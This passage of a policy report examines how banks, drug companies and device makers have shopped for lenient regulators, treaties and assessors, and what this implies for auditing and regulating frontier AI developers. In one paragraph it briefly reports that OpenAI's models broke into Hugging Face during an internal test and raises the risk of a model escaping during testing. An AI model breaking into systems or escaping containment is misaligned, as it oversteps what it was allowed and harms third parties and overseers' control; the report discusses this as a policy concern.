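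Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, got approval in March 2007 to become a thrift, regulated by the Office of Thrift Supervision (Inside Mortgage Finance, *OTS Approves Countrywide's Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete*, 2007). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that Countrywide switched regulators because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency was looking harder at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve disliked one of its riskier types of mortgage. In its 2011 conclusions, the commission wrote that the government had let financial firms pick their regulators in "a race to the weakest supervisor".

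AIG, an insurance group, got a new supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), by opening a small savings bank. The agency announced its approval in *OTS Grants AIG Federal Charter* (1999), when the group had $259 billion in assets. In later testimony on AIG's collapse, the OTS (2010) put the savings bank's assets at $1.1 billion. Owning the bank brought the whole group under the OTS, including a unit called AIG Financial Products. That unit's London office sold credit default swaps, which insure the buyer against a borrower's default. Losses on the swaps nearly bankrupted AIG in 2008, and the government rescued it with $182 billion. According to a statement published by Insurance Journal (2009), the savings bank allowed AIG to select its regulator. But AIG may simply have wanted a savings bank, and the OTS's weakness is easier to see in hindsight.

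Cases like these do not show whether the supervisors differed or whether riskier banks preferred some of them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) separates the two explanations. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners had taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The banks did not choose whose turn it was, so any consistent difference in ratings must have come from the examiners.

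Between 1996 and 2010, federal and state examiners rated the same banks, but federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. More banks failed in states where the gap between federal and state ratings was wider. Stricter federal ratings did not measurably slow banks' lending.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient partly because they worried about the local economy and partly because they had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no sign of corruption, such as examiners going easy on banks that might later hire them. Supervisors can therefore be lenient without anyone lobbying them. The study mostly covers small banks, so it does not show how supervisors would have treated a company like Countrywide.

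State supervisors disputed the study. In American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, one critic called it biased because two of its four economists worked in the Federal Reserve system. Amit Seru, another of the four, explained that the ratings were confidential, so the researchers needed colleagues with access to them. The objection is less serious because the result comes mainly from counting ratings rather than from the researchers' judgment.

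Before the financial crisis, Rosen (2005) found that banks generally earned higher returns after changing supervisors and did not fail more often, as one would expect if competition between supervisors were healthy. Rezende's later evidence on failures is less favorable. In July 2009, federal and state regulators issued a joint statement, FFIEC (2009), under which supervisors should turn away banks that apply to switch while facing serious enforcement action, and should leave an incoming bank's rating in place. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, then abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

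### Removing guarantees from swaps

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Banks sell swaps to customers and trade them with one another. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required dealers to report their swaps and to trade the most common kinds on open electronic platforms. These rules applied to trading abroad only if it had "a direct and significant connection" with American commerce. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, had to decide which trading met this test.

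The five largest American banks met the CFTC more than 300 times between 2010 and 2013, according to the Reuters investigation *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015). The CFTC's 2013 guidance covered foreign affiliates whose American parent guaranteed their debts. Almost every swap carried such a guarantee at the time, so the guidance looked broad, but a footnote limited it to explicit promises of support. The banks then asked clients to trade without the guarantee, and by mid-2014 they had removed it from hundreds of thousands of contracts. They recorded the trades in London affiliates, where most of the American rules no longer applied.

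The monthly volume recorded for American banks in the market where dealers trade euro interest-rate swaps with one another fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. The banks were trading as much as before, but their London affiliates were now counted as European in the data.

Banks usually practise regulatory arbitrage on rules they did not write, but here they had also lobbied over the wording. A former bank official told Levinson that the banks' lead lawyer had suggested dropping the guarantees in 2012, while the CFTC was still working on the guidance. The lawyer said the idea came up only after the guidance was final. If the official is right, the banks had lobbied for a gap they already planned to use.

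The banks had a reasonable explanation for the change. Executives said that European trading platforms were turning American banks away to avoid the CFTC's jurisdiction and that foreign clients were threatening to leave. ISDA's *Summer Reading* (2015), a reply from the swaps industry's trade association, adds that foreign clients have to follow their own countries' rules and often prefer a local counterparty to avoid following two sets. Banks still had to report the trades and follow American rules for swaps with American clients.

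The banks' lobby group argued that removing guarantees made the United States safer, because the parent no longer owed anything if the affiliate failed. This argument holds only if the parent would let its affiliate fail. Clients paid about the same for swaps without a guarantee, which suggests that many expected the parent to pay anyway. Clients may also have had little bargaining power, since JPMorgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank.

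Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues estimate that American banks moved up to 60% of their privately negotiated derivatives business abroad, mostly to less regulated places. *Designing Regulation for Mobile Financial Markets* (Beylin, 2020) shows that American customers used more swaps after the reform than before it, but trading between dealers in the United States fell by nearly half. American banks' worldwide trading with other dealers stayed about the same, so they had moved this trading abroad rather than stopped it.

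Beylin concludes that banks cannot easily escape rules that protect customers, because the customers stay where they are. Rules meant to limit risk to the whole financial system are easier to escape, because two dealers can trade with each other almost anywhere. A government can still pursue such goals on its own, but it has fewer ways to do so, and they tend to be harder to pass and enforce.

Later data are mixed. A study of American banks' derivatives from 2000 to 2025 found large declines in the interest-rate and credit default swaps that Dodd-Frank affected most (summarised by its author in *Has Dodd-Frank Improved or Impeded Swap Markets?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Currency and equity swaps, which are exempt from some of the rules, grew substantially.

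The CFTC was slow to respond. It wrote to five banks asking about the missing guarantees, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. In June 2015 it proposed applying its collateral rules to some of the affiliates. In October 2016 it proposed closing the gap completely, but it did not adopt that proposal before the administration changed in January 2017.

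### Citing other countries' delay

In 2017 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, completed Basel III, its response to the financial crisis. The most disputed of the final rules limits how far a large bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. If the standard formula requires $8 billion of capital and the bank's models produce a figure of $4 billion, the bank must hold at least 72.5% of the standard amount, or $5.8 billion. The committee's standards have no legal force in a jurisdiction until it adopts them, so banks could argue about them again at home.

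In July 2023 American regulators proposed a version that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16% overall. The banks ran a public campaign against it. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, complained that it would make his bank hold about 30% more capital than a European competitor. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr, offered to cut the increase for the largest banks to 9%. The regulators had not adopted a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and their new leaders began work on a lighter one.

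European and British banks could then cite the United States. The EU applied most of its rules on time in January 2025, but the European Commission twice postponed the part that covers banks' trading, saying that American banks did not yet face equivalent rules. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, postponed its whole package three times. In January 2025 it said it was waiting for more clarity about American plans.

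| Jurisdiction | Start date planned in mid-2023 | Later start dates | Role of other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 2025 | None set by January 2026 | Banks objected that European requirements were lower |
| EU, most rules | January 2025 | No change | Little effect on the date |
| EU, trading rules | January 2025 | January 2026, then January 2027 | The Commission cited competition with American banks |
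| United Kingdom | January 2025 | July 2025, January 2026, then January 2027 | The regulator cited uncertainty about the American rules |

American banks used lower European requirements to oppose the American proposal, and the resulting American delay then became a reason for delay in Europe and Britain. The concern about competition was partly justified. A client can easily take a large trade from a bank in Paris to one in New York, so a rule that binds only the Paris bank may move the business without making anyone safer. That concern is much weaker for ordinary mortgages, where American banks hardly compete with European ones. The EU postponed the trading rules but kept to its date for most of the others, which fits this difference.

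### Lobbying the Basel Committee itself

Researchers disagree about how much influence banks had on the committee's standards, mainly on Basel II, the 2004 agreement that let large banks use their own models to set some of their capital requirements. In *From Failure to Failure* (2012), the political scientist Ranjit Lall argues that large international banks captured the process because they were involved early, when few others were following it, and that smaller banks and banks in developing countries were left worse off. Lall expected Basel III to fall short for similar reasons.

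Kevin Young examined the same negotiations in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012) and found that banks had excellent access, but only some of their lobbying changed the text. For example, the committee let banks estimate how likely each borrower was to default but rejected the full loan portfolio models the industry wanted.

Both accounts can be largely right, because banks may get the basic design they want by arriving early and then lose many arguments about the details. Lall's evidence fits the claim about arriving early, and Young's is a good reason not to infer influence from the number of meetings. Basel III also suggests that banks' best chance to influence the rules may come after the committee has finished. They failed to keep the limit on models out of the 2017 agreement, but they did much better when national regulators had to put it into law.

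### Which methods suit AI developers

Moving work abroad does little for a company that sells AI models, because most rules on frontier models apply where the model is sold. It would help against a rule tied to the place of training, such as a copyright law that covers only copying inside the country. Moving training would also be slower than moving a swap. In 2012 Goldman Sachs asked clients for standing permission to transfer their trades between affiliates whenever it wished, whereas a large data centre takes years to build and needs chips that the United States may not let the company export.

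Beylin's distinction between risk to customers and system-wide risk applies well to AI. A country can protect its own users by regulating sales, since a developer has to sell there to reach them. But a model whose weights are stolen, or that escapes during internal testing, can harm people in a country where the developer has sold nothing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a country that regulates only sales could do little about a similar test abroad.

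Developers cannot switch supervisors as American banks did, because New York and the EU each have authority over any developer that operates there. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to Governor Newsom would have given them a similar choice, between the EU's Code and a voluntary federal agreement. Auditors are a more immediate risk, because Illinois will require large developers to hire their own auditors. Although an auditor may have no other financial interest in the company, it will still want to keep the client. Rezende's results are a reason to check whether developers that change auditors get better reports.

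Rewording contracts works only if a definition leaves a gap. The American state laws have closed two obvious gaps by counting affiliates' revenue and the computing power used in later training. Internal use may be a larger gap in the EU, where the duties depend on putting a model on the market. A developer could keep its strongest model in-house and sell smaller models that it helped to train. California's law covers this better because it requires large developers' safety frameworks to include internal use.

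Citing other countries is the easiest method for AI developers to copy, since they don't have to move or restructure anything. Politicians already do it for AI. Britain's business secretary said in December 2026 that no country acting alone could pass a law on independent pre-release testing. Governments had agreed on a text and a date for Basel III, so anyone could see who was late. They have agreed on neither for frontier AI, so a government can wait for the others without missing a deadline.

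## How drug companies have chosen assessors, treaties and launch countries

A drug company needs approval in each market before it can sell there, so it cannot avoid a country's rules by recording its sales in London, as American banks did with swaps. In most rich countries, a public body then bargains over the price. But companies can often influence who assesses a product, which international body sets the patent rules, and which country gets a new drug first. They have also gained when the US government pressed other governments.

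### Choosing the lead agency for a medicine

The European Medicines Agency assesses many of the newest drugs, including new cancer drugs, for the whole EU. For most other drugs, if a company wants to sell in several member states, one national agency does the main assessment. Under the mutual recognition procedure, the company gets its drug approved in one country and then asks others to accept that approval. Under the decentralised procedure, which is for drugs that no member state has approved yet, the company applies to several countries at once and chooses one of them to lead the assessment. The other agencies can object only if they see a potentially serious risk to public health.

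National agencies earn fees for assessing drugs, so they have a reason to attract applications. *Harmonising and competing for medicines regulation* (Abraham and Lewis, 1999) drew on 42 interviews with regulators, industry scientists and company managers in Brussels, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain. At least half of the regulators feared that competition for fees and the harmonising of safety standards threatened public health, and the Swedish regulators worried most. Most of the industry interviewees expected no harm. The agencies competed on "turnaround speed", according to a report in The Pharma Letter, a trade publication, on another study by the same researchers.

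Abraham and Lewis could not check either side's view, because the procedures were secret. Their interviews are good evidence that agencies felt pressure to be quick, but a quick agency may have more staff rather than be more lenient. The other agencies' right to object also limits what a company can gain by picking a weak lead agency. The interviews are more than 25 years old and predate the decentralised procedure.

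### Choosing a notified body for a medical device

Makers of medical devices, such as hip replacements and pacemakers, have had a much freer choice of assessor. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a high-risk device may go on sale. In the EU, the manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, usually a private company, to make that decision. National authorities appoint and supervise these bodies, according to written evidence in UK Parliament's *Regulation of medical implants*. Once a notified body has certified a device, the manufacturer can sell it in every member state, so a lenient body in one country affects patients in all of them.

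In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the system with a fictitious hip replacement. Their reporters posed as a Chinese device company and based the design on a metal hip that its maker had recalled worldwide. The file they prepared stated that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. They asked 14 notified bodies in five countries for quotations.

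Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reports that the fake hip's file passed as an acceptable design. Notified bodies competed on price, speed and promised success rates, and their prices for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. A Slovak body offered advice that the rules forbade, and a Hungarian one said that clients rarely failed, if ever. An official at ITC, a Czech body, told the reporters that ITC was on the manufacturers' side, "not on the side of patients", and later said it complied fully with the law.

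The reporters also visited ITC's partner company in Seoul, which had over 1,000 clients. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a sales presentation in which the staff effectively guaranteed the hip access to the European market.

Much of what the reporters recorded was sales talk, which is good evidence of what the notified bodies thought their customers wanted. A salesperson may promise more than an assessor would deliver, though, and the investigation does not show how often the bodies certified dangerous devices.

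A week later the House of Commons science committee reported that implant makers were "forum shopping" by seeking approval in the member states with the least stringent regimes. According to UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012), the committee wanted a public record of every approach a manufacturer made to any notified body, so that outsiders could see which manufacturers had shopped around. It also wanted unannounced audits at least once a year. The French company PIP had filled breast implants with unapproved silicone, and the notified body that certified its quality system had not discovered this. The EU's Court of Justice later ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules then in force to make surprise visits or examine the implants.

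The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017 that have applied since 2021. Manufacturers must now tell a notified body if another one has refused the device, or if they withdrew an earlier application before a decision. Notified bodies must make surprise visits, but only once every five years. National authorities also had to reapprove the notified bodies under tougher conditions.

Because of that last reform, few notified bodies had qualified when the rules took effect, and manufacturers could not get certificates in time. The EU has repeatedly extended the period in which older devices can stay on sale, which now runs to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports 51 bodies qualified under the main regulation, compared with the *BMJ*'s earlier count of over 70 under the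 old rules.

The Commission's evaluation found that the stricter rules had made devices safer, but often at disproportionate cost, and that notified bodies still differed in their practice. According to Amand-Eeckhout's (2026) briefing on the proposal, the evaluation also found delays in patients' access to devices. In December 2025, thirteen years after the fake hip, the Commission therefore proposed to simplify the rules and loosen some requirements on manufacturers. It also proposed bringing experts from other member states into the supervision of notified bodies to make their practice more consistent.

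### Moving patent rules from one treaty to another

The best-documented case of forum shopping by companies concerns patents on medicines. Until the 1990s, countries could largely decide whether to grant such patents. India and Brazil granted patents on processes for making drugs but not on the drugs themselves, so local companies could find another way to make a foreign drug and sell it cheaply.

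The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, administered the main patent treaty. In the 1970s developing countries asked it to make the treaty more flexible, and rich countries came to want it less flexible. By 1985 the talks had failed. American companies that wanted stronger patents saw no prospect of getting them through WIPO, according to *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010).

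Drug companies turned to trade law to seek stronger patent protection abroad. Edmund Pratt, the chief executive of Pfizer, chaired the business committee that advised the US president on trade, and worked with John Opel of IBM to have weak foreign patent protection treated as a trade problem. In 1984 Congress extended Section 301 of US trade law, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices, to cover intellectual property. The next year an advisory task force that included Opel and the drug company Merck recommended adding intellectual property to the world trade talks, which began in 1986.

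The US trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, favored the idea but told Pratt and Opel that European and Japanese governments felt no pressure from their own industries. "Can you get it?" he asked. Pratt and Opel recruited other chief executives, and 13 companies formed the Intellectual Property Committee to build support. Four of them were drug companies: Pfizer, Merck, Bristol-Myers and Johnson & Johnson.

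India and Brazil resisted until 1989, arguing that intellectual property belonged at WIPO. Meanwhile the United States opened investigations against them, and against Thailand, under a new version of Section 301. Sell argues that this changed the consequences of refusing. The two countries had thought they were choosing between WIPO and the trade talks, but by the late 1980s the alternative to a multilateral agreement was continued American pressure on each country separately. They hoped that an agreement would at least end the pressure.

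The result was TRIPS, the 1994 agreement on trade-related intellectual property rights. It requires every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to grant patents on medicines, although the poorest countries have extra time. If a country does not comply, other members can seek permission to impose trade sanctions on it.

Sell rejects the idea that the companies simply captured the government. Film, music and book companies preferred bilateral negotiations, where threats had already worked, and the trade representative's office had to persuade them to support a multilateral agreement. Yeutter also asked companies to lobby abroad for something he wanted. The companies and the officials needed each other, so it is hard to say which side was using the other.

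Braithwaite and Drahos (2000), in *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles*, distinguish several ways a powerful state can shift forums. It can move an issue to another organisation, abandon an organisation, or pursue the same aim in two organisations at once so that they compete for its favour. It can also keep an issue from reaching an organisation where the state might lose. Braithwaite and Drahos add that forum-shifting mattered little before the Second World War because there were too few international organisations to choose from.

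| Period | Where | Who wanted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s to 1985 | WIPO | Developing countries, then rich countries in the other direction | Stalemate |
| 1986 to 1994 | World trade talks | The US government and 13 companies | TRIPS, with trade sanctions |
| From the 1990s | Bilateral and regional trade deals | The US and EU governments and drug companies | Duties stricter than TRIPS |
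| From the 1990s | Health, human rights, biodiversity and farming bodies | Developing countries and campaigners | Some treaties, and many non-binding declarations |

Drug companies continued their campaign after TRIPS. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker must give regulators the results of clinical trials. The maker of a generic, a cheaper copy, normally shows only that its version behaves the same way in the body, and the regulator otherwise relies on the original trials. For several years, data exclusivity forbids regulators from relying on those trials. During that time, a generic company has to repeat the trials or wait, even if the drug has no patent.

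TRIPS requires countries to protect trial data only against "unfair commercial use". The drug industry and the US government argued that this required data exclusivity, and they asked for it explicitly in bilateral deals. *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World* (Diependaele, Cockbain and Sterckx, 2016) traces how the terms expanded. The 2004 agreement with Chile required at least five years of exclusivity for medicines. Singapore's agreement, from the same year, covered every approval, not just those for new substances. The Central American agreement could block a generic company in a country where the original maker had never sold the drug. However, the 2007 revision of Peru's agreement softened the terms.

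After the United States introduced five years of data exclusivity in 1984, the European drug industry argued that this gave American competitors an advantage and that the EU should offer longer protection. The EU adopted at least six years in 1987 and ten in 2004. The drug companies wanted more regulation because data exclusivity restricts their competitors, whereas banks later used foreign rules to argue for less.

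Trade deals now go well beyond the minimum that multilateral treaties set (Burri and Vasquez, 2024). Some also limit the grounds on which a government may license a patented drug to another manufacturer without the owner's consent, according to *TRIPS, the Doha declaration and paragraph 6 decision*. Park and Stone's draft paper, *Firms Lobbying for Preferential Trade*, uses lobbying disclosures and press coverage. It finds that members of PhRMA, the American drug industry's association, lobby both the US trade representative and Congress more once talks on a deal begin, and more again after the parties sign. Companies with seats on the government's main trade advisory committee increase only their lobbying of the trade representative, to whom they already have access.

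The rules seem to have made medicines more expensive. Tenni, Moir and colleagues (2022), in *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, reviewed 91 quantitative studies and found that requirements beyond those in TRIPS were generally associated with higher prices and later access. Many of the studies of trade deals are forecasts, which depend on their assumptions, but there is also observed evidence from Jordan, where data exclusivity kept generic competitors away from 79% of the medicines that 21 multinationals launched between 2001 and 2006. Infojustice, a site on intellectual property policy, reports that medicine prices rose 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points a year faster once countries adopted data exclusivity. The researchers controlled for national wealth and health spending, but the countries that adopted it may have differed in other ways.

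Poorer countries and campaigners responded by changing forums too. They raised patents at the World Health Organization, in United Nations human rights bodies, and in talks on biodiversity and plant genetic resources, where officials were more sympathetic to their interests. Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, calls this strategy regime shifting. The countries and campaigners also won a concession inside the WTO, whose members declared at Doha in 2001 that governments could use the flexibility in TRIPS to protect public health.

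These efforts gave developing countries arguments and some legal protection, but most of the new texts were not backed by sanctions. Meanwhile, the United States could offer countries access to its market if they gave up the same flexibility. Opponents also shopped for forums, as research on venue shopping predicts, but they could rarely reach one with comparable power.

### Launching late where prices are low

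Many governments cap drug prices based on what other countries pay, a practice called external reference pricing. A company that accepts a low price in one country may therefore have to lower its price elsewhere. Within the EU, traders can also buy a drug where it is cheap and resell it where it is expensive.

Suppose a company sells a million packs a year in a large country at €100 each. A smaller country offers €60 a pack for 100,000 packs. If production costs almost nothing, the smaller market is worth €6 million a year. But if the large country sets its price at the average of the two, the price there falls to €80 and the company loses €20 million a year. The company earns more by staying out of the smaller country, or by delaying its launch there until the large country's price matters less.

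*The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (Danzon, Wang and Wang, 2005) followed 85 new drugs in 25 markets in the 1990s. Of the possible launches, 55% took place. The United States got 73 of the drugs, Germany 66 and Britain 64, while Portugal got 26 and New Zealand 28. Countries with lower expected prices or smaller markets waited longer, after adjustment for income and other differences. Countries from which traders were likely to resell drugs waited longer still.

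That study could not easily separate companies' fear of copied prices from the low appeal of poor markets. *Reference Pricing as a Deterrent to Entry* (Maini and Pammolli, 2023) modelled companies' launch decisions in Europe and estimated that, without reference pricing, delays in eight lower-income European countries would have been up to a year shorter per drug. The model's results suggest that rich countries' pricing rules partly cause the delays in poorer ones.

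Governments cause some delays, because officials can take a long time to decide whether to pay for a drug. In 2023 the European Commission proposed giving companies two extra years of protection from competitors if they launched in every member state. The industry objected that it did not control how fast national authorities worked.

AI developers do not share drug companies' reason for avoiding low-price countries, because governments do not set the price of a chatbot subscription by looking at prices abroad. But jurisdictions do copy each other's safety rules. New York brought its law into line with California's, and Illinois built on both. A developer may therefore fight a small jurisdiction's rule, even one that costs little to comply with, because it expects larger jurisdictions to adopt it. Withholding a model from the small jurisdiction would do little to prevent this, because legislators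 elsewhere can copy the law whether or not the model is on sale there.

### The British price dispute of 2025

Britain pays relatively little for new medicines. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether the National Health Service should buy a drug by comparing its cost with the years of healthy life it adds. For over two decades, NICE normally recommended drugs that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per year gained. Under a voluntary scheme, companies also pay the government back part of their sales revenue. In 2025 the repayment rate on newer medicines rose to 22.9%, far more than companies had expected, and talks about lowering it ended without agreement that August.

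In September the American company Merck, which operates in Britain as MSD, abandoned a £1 billion research centre already under construction in London. It blamed successive governments for undervaluing new medicines. AstraZeneca paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge, and Eli Lilly paused a planned laboratory in London. The companies had begun to carry out their exit threats, but they also had other reasons. Merck had announced worldwide cost cuts in July, and the threat of American tariffs was drawing drug investment to the United States. AstraZeneca had also cancelled a £450 million vaccine plant near Liverpool in January, but that dispute was about a government subsidy.

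President Trump had meanwhile ordered his officials to bring American drug prices down to the level of other rich countries, which he accused of leaving Americans to pay for research. The policy tied American prices to foreign ones, so a low price in Britain could now cost a company money in the United States, its largest market. In August Eli Lilly announced that it would raise the British list price of Mounjaro, its weight-loss and diabetes drug, by up to 170%. In September Trump threatened tariffs of 100% on imported branded drugs.

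The two governments announced an agreement on 1 December 2025. Britain agreed to raise the net price it pays for new medicines by 25%, cap the repayment at 15%, and raise NICE's range to £25,000–£35,000 from April 2026. The United States agreed to exempt British medicines from the new tariffs and not to open a Section 301 case over British drug prices during Trump's term. For a drug that gives a patient half a year of healthy life, the most NICE would normally accept rises from £15,000 to £17,500. The lower repayment lets a company keep £85 of every £100 of sales instead of about £77.

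The British government put the cost at about £1 billion over the first three years. Critics expected the cost to rise well beyond that and the money to come out of other care. Ministers argued that patients would get drugs that NICE had been turning down. That is a real benefit to those patients, but the same money might have done more good elsewhere in the health service.

It is hard to tell how much the cancelled investments contributed, because the tariff threat came at the same time and was probably enough by itself to make Britain negotiate. The two kinds of pressure could reinforce each other without the companies coordinating with the White House. PhRMA had for years asked American trade officials to treat foreign price controls as trade barriers, so the administration was acting on a familiar complaint.

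The case makes British ministers' fears about an AI law more reasonable in one respect, because Washington used trade to change a domestic British policy and Britain gave way within months. But drug prices affect American companies' revenue directly, while a law that copied California's duties would cost them little. Britain's concessions also did not secure lasting goodwill, since the United States suspended its technology agreement with Britain later the same month.

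### The drug lag

Drug companies can also put pressure on one government by pointing out that another's regulator is faster. In 1962 Congress required them to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

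American approvals then slowed. *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two countries over the following decade and found that Britain had received more new drugs and had usually received them earlier. Critics of the FDA called this the drug lag and argued that patients were dying because of the agency's caution. The argument had force because patients who die waiting for a drug are much less visible than patients harmed by a bad one.

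In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in exchange for meeting review deadlines. The agency hired more reviewers, and approval times roughly halved over the next decade. Kessler and colleagues (1996), FDA officials who had a stake in the answer, found that the United States approved drugs about as fast as Britain in the early 1990s and faster than Germany and Japan. Independent researchers later found a clear American lead. In *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2012), the median review from 2001 to 2010 took 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European agency and 393 in Canada. Of the drugs approved in the United States and at least one of the other two, 64% were approved in the United States first. For 2011 to 2015 the medians were 306 days in the United States and 383 in Europe.

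The FDA sped up its reviews while still requiring proof that drugs work, so much of the lag came from a shortage of reviewers. A drug's launch date also depends on when the company applies, which the regulator does not control. Faster review may still have reduced safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs did, although FDA staff disputed the analysis.

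The device industry later made a similar argument, with Europe as the faster regulator. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) reports that participants in a 2011 congressional debate described the European system variously as "slick and efficient" and "opaque and patchy". In an April 2012 blog post, Cohen (2012) reported on the FDA's reply, a leaked document about unsafe and ineffective devices that the EU had approved. Europe's lead therefore included some devices that would have left Americans worse off.

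Franco and Haefliger (2025), in *Competition of regulatory ecosystems in approving medicines*, examine how the EU could attract more investment. Armstrong, writing for their university, reports that they worked with the German company Merck KGaA (separate from the American Merck) and recommended that the EU approve drugs faster than other regulators. Regulators could not all follow that advice successfully, because only one can be fastest. Comparing approval speeds can help explain why one agency is slow, but a ranking alone cannot show that its standards are too high.

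### The closest parallel to AI auditors

Choosing a notified body is most like choosing an auditor under the rules that Illinois will apply to large AI developers from 2028, because in both cases the company chooses and pays a private assessor. The draft Great American AI Act is even more similar, because its auditors would need a federal licence, much as notified bodies need a national authority's approval. Choosing the lead agency for a medicine is a weaker parallel, because the agency is a public authority and other agencies can challenge its work.

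Unlike an EU notified body, an Illinois auditor cannot keep a product off the market. A manufacturer needs a certificate to sell a high-risk device in the EU, so a lenient notified body can give it access to the entire market. An Illinois audit covers only compliance, and the developer can sell its model while the auditor works. The developer therefore has less to gain from a lenient auditor, though it may still want to avoid fines and embarrassing findings. A strict auditor can also achieve less. PIP filled its implants with the wrong silicone while holding a certificate for its quality system, and a developer could similarly pass an audit of its procedures with a dangerous model.

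The market for auditors will also be much smaller. An auditor with five clients of equal size loses 20% of its income when one leaves, while a firm with 1,000 loses 0.1%. Illinois's ban on other financial ties does not remove this dependence. However, shopping is easier to spot when there are so few clients. A state could require each developer to disclose every auditor it approached and why it changed auditors, as the House of Commons committee wanted for implants. This would take very little paperwork because there are only a handful of developers.

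Lenient AI auditors would be harder to detect from results than lenient assessors of medical devices or banks. A register of hip operations in England and Wales showed that one company's metal hip implants were failing unusually often, which led to a worldwide recall in 2010. Economists could compare banks' ratings with later failures. Catastrophes from AI should be far too rare for such statistics, and a developer's smaller incidents may be weak evidence of how lenient its auditor is, so regulators would have to repeat some audits to check them.

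Strict requirements for auditors could cause a shortage like the one Europe had with notified bodies. Few firms have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and some that do may already work for one. If too few qualify by 2028, developers will have a reasonable case for postponing the audits.

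## Whether competition between jurisdictions lowers or raises standards

Governments have reacted in opposite ways when companies can take their business elsewhere. Britain postponed its bank capital rules while it waited for the United States, but the EU tightened its rules on medical devices after learning how lenient some assessors were. Two theories predict which way standards will move. In a race to the bottom, governments loosen rules one after another to keep or attract business. Under the Brussels effect, companies apply the EU's rules worldwide because following one standard is cheaper than following several. Each theory applies only under certain conditions, and AI meets some of them.

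### The race to the bottom

The theory assumes that companies can move the regulated activity to a place with looser rules, and that governments value that business enough to change their rules for it. It also assumes that the rules cost enough to affect where companies operate, since they also consider access to customers, skilled workers and energy.

Suppose two countries each get 10 units of benefit from a safety rule, and a country that drops the rule alone attracts business worth 15 from the other. If both keep the rule, each has 10. If only one drops it, that country has 15 and the other has −5. If both drop it, no business moves and each has 0. Each country does better by dropping the rule whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up with 0 instead of 10. But if the business is worth only 4, a country that drops the rule gives up 10 to gain 4, so neither has a reason to do it.

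*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviewed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance. It found few cases where firms crossed borders because of differences in regulation and governments also set their rules to influence those moves. More often, politics inside each jurisdiction produced different rules in different places. Where rules did become more alike, it was usually because of deliberate harmonisation or imitation.

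The review grew out of a 2008 conference where, as Lamoreaux recalls in *Antitrust Regulation*, Congressman Barney Frank described how effectively businesses opposed new rules by claiming they would have to move. Lamoreaux asked whether Congress had any way to assess such claims, and Frank replied that legislators needed scholars to help them do so. Lamoreaux and Carruthers were surprised by how few real cases they found. Even the most cited one, New Jersey's effort from 1889 to attract companies with permissive corporate law, turned out to be overstated.

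This is good evidence against taking companies' threats to leave at face value. It is weaker evidence that competition does no harm, because when ministers drop a law for fear that companies will leave, there is no migration to measure.

AI developers mostly can't escape rules on frontier models by moving, because most of those rules apply wherever the model is sold. Governments do compete hard for AI investment, but only some rules cost enough to give developers a reason to move. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which forecasts how the EU's rules would spread, reports the European Commission's estimate that its original proposal would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system. A study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17%. Publishing a safety framework costs a frontier developer a far smaller share of what it spends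 on training.

The closest thing to a race to the bottom in frontier AI came when British ministers postponed an AI bill, partly for fear of losing investment and models. But the delay left Britain's standards unchanged, and no other government has since cited Britain as a reason to loosen its own.

### Trading up and the Brussels effect

David Vogel, a political scientist, argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that freer trade often strengthens consumer and environmental standards. The best-known mechanism is the California effect. Companies that sell in California have to meet its strict rules, and if making a single version of a product saves them money, they sell the compliant version elsewhere too. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, reports that virtually all the scholars who had examined the race to the bottom disputed it.

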